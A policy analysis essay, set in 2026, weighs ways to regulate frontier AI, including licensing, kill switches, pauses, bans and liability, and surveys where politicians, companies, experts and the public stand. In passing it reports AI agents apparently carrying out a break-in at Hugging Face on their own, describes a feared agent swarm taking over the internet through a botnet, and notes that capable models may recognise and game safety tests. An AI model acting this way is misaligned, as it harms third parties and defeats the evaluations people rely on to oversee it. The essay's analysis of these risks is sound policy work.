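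The risk of political abuse is a more serious objection. An official who can approve a model could demand favours from its developer, punish a company that criticised the president, or object to the model's political views. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made such abuse easier to imagine, because one official justified it by saying the company had damaged the government's trust. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

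However, that shutdown happened without a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues argue that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does, and a statute could add the published criteria and right of appeal that Anthropic could not count on in June.

Those protections would not remove the danger. The new regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, and the president can fire the commerce secretary at will. An independent commission with members from both parties would be harder for a president to direct, although recent court rulings have weakened the legal protection of such commissions.

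### Emergency stops

An emergency power affects a company only when something appears to be going badly wrong, so it is normally much less of a burden than a licence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

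Companies can reasonably be required to build shutdown and throttling controls. A company needs to be able to stop its own agents whether or not an official asks it to, and throttling would let it limit a dangerous model without cutting off every hospital that uses it. Giving the government power to order the use of these controls is more controversial because officials would have to act before they had much proof.

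How much proof they should need depends on the size of the disaster. Stopping a model is worthwhile, on a simple view, if:

chance of disaster × loss from disaster > cost of stopping

If a developer earns $50 billion a year from one model, taking it offline for a week costs about $1 billion in revenue. Assume that the stop would certainly prevent the disaster:

| Loss from the disaster | Chance that justifies a one-week stop |
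|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% |
| $39 billion | 2.6% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% |

A standard of near-certainty therefore makes sense for a disaster that barely reaches the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft, but it is far too demanding for a pandemic. American civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A judge who applied that test to a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion would let the model stay online, although the expected loss is 100 times the cost of stopping it for a week.

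*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is plausible if the new law displaced export control, which doesn't require the government to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge. The draft does protect companies better against arbitrary decisions, but that goal conflicts with making dangerous releases easier to stop.

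But if officials acted on a 0.1% chance, they would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and companies might stop telling them about ambiguous warning signs. Legislators can reduce the conflict between acting too early and acting too late by requiring more proof for longer stops. In American federal courts, a judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days, and a longer injunction requires a hearing. An AI law could similarly let an official stop a model for three days on limited evidence, then require a judge to approve anything longer.

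Even a well-designed emergency power may be used too late. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would set off a shutdown, who would have authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Homeland Security could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the Hugging Face break-in before anyone had traced it to the company. An emergency power therefore needs compulsory monitoring and fast reporting. It also can't shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

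### Pauses and bans

A pause stops development for a period or until some condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. A bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of AI (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development.

Someone can support a ban without believing that catastrophe is likely. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, licensing it is pointless. In the licensing example above, two of the ten dangerous models passed the test. That failure rate might be tolerable if the risk were a cyberattack, but if one uncontrollable model could permanently end human control, a regulator that missed one in five would only delay the disaster. The tests are also likely to become less reliable for the most dangerous models, because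 more capable models are better at recognising when someone is testing them.

This argument is valid, but it relies on the claim that the first uncontrollable model could do irreversible harm. Someone who expects people to contain early failures, as they contained the incidents of 2026, has much less reason to accept a ban. A ban would also mean giving up medical and scientific advances whose value nobody can estimate well.

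The proposal has practical problems even for those who accept the argument. A law against superintelligence has to define something that doesn't exist yet. If the definition requires a system to outperform people at everything, inspectors may not recognise such a system until someone has built it. Sanders and Casar try to avoid this by listing precursor traits, but a broad list can cover products that people already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The article also reports that Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

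The narrower ban is easier to define because it targets a process rather than a level of intelligence. Defining it still isn't easy, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. Legislators would have to decide how much of the work people must still do, and whether approving a hundred experiments a day without reading them counts as human oversight.

The SAFE AI Act would leave such decisions to CAISI. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs they use, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is more flexible than a statutory ban, because officials could tighten or loosen the limits as evidence came in. But it would also give an agency with a small staff power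 over how fast a whole industry advances, a decision Congress might reasonably want to make itself.

Verification is manageable inside one country. Evaluators who work in a company's offices can see what it is training and who is doing the research. Between rival countries it is much harder, and the history of arms control suggests that agreements tend to follow what inspectors can check:

- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections.
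- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Very large data centres are easy to detect, like atmospheric nuclear tests, because satellites can see them and they use enormous amounts of electricity. A new training method is closer to a biological weapons laboratory, which is easier to hide. As dangerous AI work requires less computing power, more of it becomes hard to detect.

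A country can pause alone, but the United States would lose most of its lead over China in a long pause. A pause on training also doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods or companies from buying chips. If efficiency triples in a year, the first training run after a one-year pause gets three times as much out of the same hardware, so abilities could jump when development resumes. The extra year to prepare may be worth that jump if safety researchers can learn what they need from existing models.

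A pause also needs a condition for ending it. Without one, supporters can always ask for another six months, and opponents can declare that the pause has succeeded whenever the delay becomes expensive. A pause that lasts until models meet a published safety standard is a form of licensing with a very demanding test.

### Liability instead of permission

The law can make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of deciding in advance what they may do. In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Either rule gives a company a financial reason to use what it knows about its own models to prevent harm, and legislators don't have to predict which safeguards will work.

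The economist Steven Shavell set out the limits of this approach in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works badly when a company can't pay for all the damage it might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Both are true of AI catastrophes. Take a company worth $500 billion that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A safety measure costs $600 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points:

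| | Expected yearly saving | Worth $600 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion | Yes |
| Company, if victims always win | 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million | No |
| Company, if victims win half the time | $250 million | No |

The company would rationally skip a measure that society should want. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer will inspect a risky client and charge it more, but insurers have limited funds too. American nuclear operators share an insurance pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any damage above that.

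The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. OpenAI might then owe far more for the Hugging Face break-in than its victims lost. This would make companies pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe while they can still afford to. But judges would have to estimate how close each accident came to catastrophe, and experts disagree about that.

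Developers already face several kinds of lawsuit. In the class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs must overcome the defence that the agents acted on their own. The SAFE AI Act would largely remove that defence in future cases by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI, the maker of a companion chatbot, over her son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a final ruling on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

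A suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 goes much further, seeking to block continued development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups brought it against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A decision on the merits could take years.

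The groups will find it hard to show that they can sue, because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and a future catastrophe hasn't cost them anything yet. The state's supreme court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can meet the requirement if it diverts staff and resources to respond to a threat. Even if the suit goes ahead, a judge with no technical staff would have to decide whether to impose a pause that Congress has declined to enact. The groups might achieve more before any trial, since a court could order the companies to hand over internal documents about the risks.

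The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability as a backstop for other rules and warns against a blanket safe harbour, which would protect companies that follow the rules from being sued. This seems right because rules for AI will often be out of date. A developer that passed every required test but ignored an obvious new danger should still be liable for the damage. A narrower protection may be reasonable, such as treating compliance as evidence of care that a victim can rebut.

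## Who supports which response, and why

The AI bills in Congress have sponsors from both parties, and some of the companies the bills would restrict say they want binding rules. But people who support regulation can want very different things. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Anthropic's draft would let most releases go ahead. People disagree more clearly about a measure's form, strength and timing.

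### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, had quit days earlier and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and this could outpace people's ability to control them. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but behaved no worse could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

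Amodei doesn't propose to halt training. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
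3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models then couldn't deceive people or hack computers to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down too early wastes time that would be more useful later, which complicates the usual argument for acting as soon as possible. His botnet forecast is harder to assess because he presents it as a worry rather than an estimate.

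Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day that a slower pace was needed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, while Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). These statements were not binding, and Axios had observed in July that no company felt able to slow down alone (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

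In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people who work at frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories soon passed 1,200, with Meta workers among them.

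The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped it attract so many names, because people could sign without believing the evidence yet justifies slowing down. So the statement is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but poor evidence of how many would use it today. Not all of them want the government to go first. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

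### What each company wants from government

Amodei has asked for progressively more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as slow. By July he had suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could test models and stop a dangerous release, and Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). In November Amodei said a good law would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole.

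The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating privately that autumn was weaker, because it would have let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. Perhaps the company thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. But legislators who read both the essays and the draft had reason to wonder which one Anthropic would fight for.

Amodei still believes in voluntary action. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

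OpenAI has moved from opposing California's SB 53 to asking for a stricter version. On 29 September Altman said the company was already "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Among the largest developers, Meta has most consistently supported voluntary measures. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the White House accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and drafted it himself (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). His stated reason was that the public needs confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already doing or had promised some of what the accord contains.

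Musk's record is mixed. He supported California's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and backed Amodei's essay. But in December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. SpaceX was also increasing its spending on AI when he called for a slower pace.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord too, but he is more sceptical of the dangers. In 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and in December of that year he warned that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier developer, so a slowdown would probably hurt its sales.

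Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in, stresses accountability. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, rejected the excuse that nobody is responsible for what an agent does. This position also suits his business because the company hosts models that other people publish, and a licensing law could hurt it much more than a rule that holds attackers responsible.

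### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies had chosen sides in the 2026 US midterm elections long before Amodei's essay. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main backers | Money announced by February 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework instead of state laws |
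| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million planned | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action and allied super PACs | Anthropic, which gave $20 million | A target of $50 million to $75 million | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

The first two groups together started with about $190 million, at least two and a half times what the third hoped to raise. These figures date from nine months before the vote, so final spending may have been much higher. Leading the Future says it wants national rules rather than no rules, but its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

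Its advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, and hardly mentioned AI policy. The result of such a race is therefore weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulation. It can still influence legislators, who learn that writing an AI law may bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI, whose chief executive wants a slower pace, but he also personally financed a group that opposes strict state laws. He and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025. Someone could consistently want strict national rules and dislike state ones. But Congress had passed no national rules, so weakening state laws would in practice have left developers with fewer duties.

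In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI. They also don't show what the lobbyists asked for, which is often more revealing than the amount spent.

### Trump's shifts in autumn 2026

Amodei's essay prompted a series of statements from the president:

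| Date | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Says that "negative forces" are raising dangers that won't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins" |
| 14 September | Calls the alarm a "hoax" and says that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president |
| 29 September | Signs the voluntary accord and promises never to stifle AI's growth |
| Early November | Says "I don't mind guardrails" and is open to working with Democrats |
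| 19 November | Tells Asia-Pacific leaders that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but rejects "globalist regulation" |

The September remarks appear in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) and *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Associated Press, 2026).

Trump's tone changed more than his policy. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he still made guardrails conditional on keeping the United States ahead of China, which he said had no such restrictions. He is wrong about China, at least for public chatbots, which need official approval there.

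News organisations disagree about exactly what Trump rejected on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he used the word "robust", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposes only global rules could still sign a strong American law. However, in Hürriyet's version of the sentence he also rejects "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence, so even the milder wording gives little reason to expect such a law.

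Trump doesn't oppose all binding measures. His administration used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models in June, and days before the November speech it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. On 14 September he said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He seems to prefer broad powers that he can use case by case to a statute that would also bind his own officials.

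Other members of the administration gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance opposed a "one-world governance structure" and told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop". His advice leaves the decision entirely to the companies, even though they say competition prevents them from stopping alone. David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called predictions of human extinction a "hoax", but he accepted that federal rules were possible if what policymakers did "actually makes sense" (White).

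### Republicans and Democrats in Congress

House leaders were closest to Trump's position. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium would hand China the lead, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American restraint. Both arguments about China are good replies to Sanders, but most of the bills before Congress don't contain a moratorium.

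Senate Republicans were less united. Thom Tillis rejected the "hoax" label and wanted the industry to write its own rules, some of which Congress could later make law. Josh Hawley wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control. He approved of the administration's informal testing but wanted "a little more process around it" to make sure it continued.

Ted Cruz's position is less clear. He blocked Mark Warner's bill in September while negotiating another that could require government approval before the launch of certain models. That second bill would also have overridden state AI laws, which he has wanted to do since at least 2025. His record suggests that he can accept a fairly strong federal rule if states cannot add their own.

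Most leading Democrats want binding rules soon but differ about who should apply them. Warner would have the National Security Agency do the testing, while Lori Trahan wants the Commerce Department to be responsible "out in the open where the public can see it". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, insists on independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest. Casar says his proposed pause would apply only to the most dangerous research, and he calls competition with China "an arms race that we need to end".

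Concern about AI also unites people who agree on little else. On 15 September Sanders, Trahan and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, all appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington.

| Who | Form | How strong and how soon | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, Vance, Johnson | Mostly voluntary | Companies decide | China must not take the lead |
| Zuckerberg | Voluntary | Audits now | Public confidence |
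| Tillis | Voluntary, then binding | Industry rules first | Companies know what is needed |
| Cruz | Binding and national | Limited, after a bipartisan deal | One rule for the whole country |
| Hawley | Binding | Government testing now | Informal testing may not last |
| Warner, Trahan, Cantwell | Binding | Testing and oversight now | Companies can't oversee themselves |
| Amodei | Binding, with voluntary first steps | A slower pace now, without a pause | Safety research needs time |
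| Sanders, Casar | Binding | A pause now and a permanent ban | AI threatens human safety |

The Congress that voters elected on 3 November 2026 takes office in January. The majority in each chamber chooses the committee chairs and largely decides which bills get a vote, so a change of control can revive a bill that Guthrie or Cruz would have left in committee. But most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, more than either party will have on its own, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. To pass a strict law, Democrats therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. This makes his November remark about working with them more important than its vague wording suggests. Tillis, one of the few Senate Republicans who openly contradicted the president on AI, is retiring.

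### Other governments

European politicians mostly accept that frontier AI needs binding rules but disagree about when the rules should take effect. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament wants the AI Office to use its powers. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, said in September 2025 that the rules for high-risk uses should wait until officials better understood their drawbacks. He was mainly worried about European competitiveness and didn't argue against having an AI law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed such a delay.

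India has chosen guidelines. Its government decided in November 2025 that it didn't need a separate AI law yet, and one of the principles it adopted was "innovation over restraint". India has much to gain from using AI in farming and medicine, and it can apply existing laws to many of the harms. It has less influence over American developers, whether or not its rules are binding.

China already has binding rules at home and wants more international governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Trump's objection to "globalist" regulation is partly a reply to such proposals, which many American officials see as an attempt to gain influence over the technology.

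### What experts think

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, want strong binding rules soon. Both supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. In October 2025 they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Steve Bannon also signed the statement. In late 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%, and said that only government regulation would make large companies do enough safety research. Paul Christiano wants a pause in AI development.

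Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", prefer to make society more resilient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, in 2023 called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argues that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same electric motor can power a blender or a guided bomb. His comparison works well for a hiring program but poorly for the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in happened during development.

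Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously still prefer light rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, opposed SB 1047 but viewed SB 53 much more favorably. He has proposed that government-approved private bodies set and check safety standards, and that developers who submit to them get some protection from lawsuits. He favors this approach partly because he worries that a government with great power over AI would abuse that power.

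The opinions of a few famous people can't show what most researchers think. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. When they asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Even specialists evidently don't hold firm probabilities, since a change in the question's wording can double the median answer.

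The survey also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Most respondents therefore did not favor a slowdown, even one that would apply equally to rivals.

Other surveys found a similar mixture of concern and reluctance. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, and 56% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. But when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report, about 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until developers could fully control it. The typical researcher in these surveys wanted more regulation than Johnson but less than Sanders.

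All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and many researchers may have changed their minds since. In the first survey, only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The 2026 employee statement is more recent, but its selection bias is worse because only supporters had a reason to sign it.

### What the public thinks

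American polls consistently find majority support for regulation, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The results below come from Gallup, Pew, the Future of Life Institute and the research group Rethink Priorities.

| Poll | Sample (US adults) | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Should AI safety and security be subject to rules? | 97% yes |
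| Gallup, the same survey | 3,128 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | Is the greater worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once it is proven safe |
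| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | 2,444 | Should there be a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |

Gallup's two questions are the easiest to compare because the same people answered both. Almost everyone wanted rules when the question included no trade-off. When the alternative was faster development, the share choosing rules was 17 percentage points lower, but still a large majority, including 79% of Republicans. Neither question specified a particular rule, so supporters of voluntary audits and supporters of licensing could both have chosen "rules".

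The 64% figure from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits, combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once someone proves it safe. The first group favours a ban, but the second favours something closer to licensing, so a politician who cites the figure as support for a ban overstates that support.

YouGov also asked about a pause in 2023 and found 58% to 61% support, depending on the framing, compared with 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll. None of these questions explained what the country might lose by pausing alone. Support would probably be lower if a question mentioned China and higher if it first described the Hugging Face break-in. Both versions could be accurate, so a single percentage can't establish what the public wants.

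Polls measure people's opinions better than they measure how much people care. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. A politician can safely ignore a large majority if the issue doesn't affect how those people vote, and campaign money is most useful in that situation. This may have changed in the past year, since AI has become a much bigger subject in American politics and local opposition to data centres has grown in both parties.

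People in other countries also tend to favour rules. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain and found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. Trust in the regulators is lower. When Pew polled 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

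### Facts, values, trust and interests

Some of these disagreements concern facts. If Sacks became convinced that extinction is a realistic danger, he would lose his main objection to strict rules. Trump's belief that China doesn't restrict AI could also be corrected. But people who agree on the facts often disagree on policy. Amodei and Christiano both expect dangerous AI soon, but only Christiano wants a pause. Narayanan and Sacks both doubt the most extreme forecasts, but Narayanan wants far more monitoring than the Trump administration has required.

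Values become important when people ask what a delay would cost. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he doesn't regard slower progress as free. Suppose (the figures are invented) that delaying AI by a year would cost a million lives through later cures, but would reduce the chance of a disaster. Counting every life equally, the delay is worthwhile if:

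cut in chance of disaster > 1 million ÷ lives lost in the disaster

To be justified, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. If the disaster killed ten million, the delay would have to lower its chance by ten percentage points. People who also count the generations that extinction would prevent would accept a still smaller reduction in the chance of extinction. Others would reject the calculation because they think a government shouldn't withhold a cure from patients who are sick now to reduce a speculative risk. More research can improve the estimates, but it can't settle which lives to count or whether such a trade is acceptable.

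Much of the dispute in Washington is about trust. Johnson trusts companies to restrain themselves, and Cantwell doesn't. Warner and Trahan both want government oversight, but by different agencies. Many Republicans regard the nonprofit groups that study catastrophic risk as hostile to the industry. Sacks and others said Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who quit, had coordinated his warning with such groups, though Coxon says he acted alone (Romoser and colleagues). This distrust also makes factual disputes harder to resolve, because each side can dismiss the other's evidence by pointing to who produced it.

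Critics treat every safety letter from a large developer as an attempt to keep out competitors. Self-interest is easy to allege but hard to prove, and The Next Web rightly calls this a charge, not a proven motive. A more useful test is whether people give something up by holding a position. Nvidia dislikes a slowdown and Meta prefers promises it drafted itself, but neither company gives anything up by saying so, so these positions aren't much evidence of what the companies believe about the risks. Anthropic gave up sales when it stopped releasing new advanced models in November. The employees who asked for tools to slow AI down may have risked more personally, since many of them own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Even they might gain if a coordinated slowdown protected their companies' lead, so the best evidence would be a company accepting a rule that helps its rivals catch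 up.
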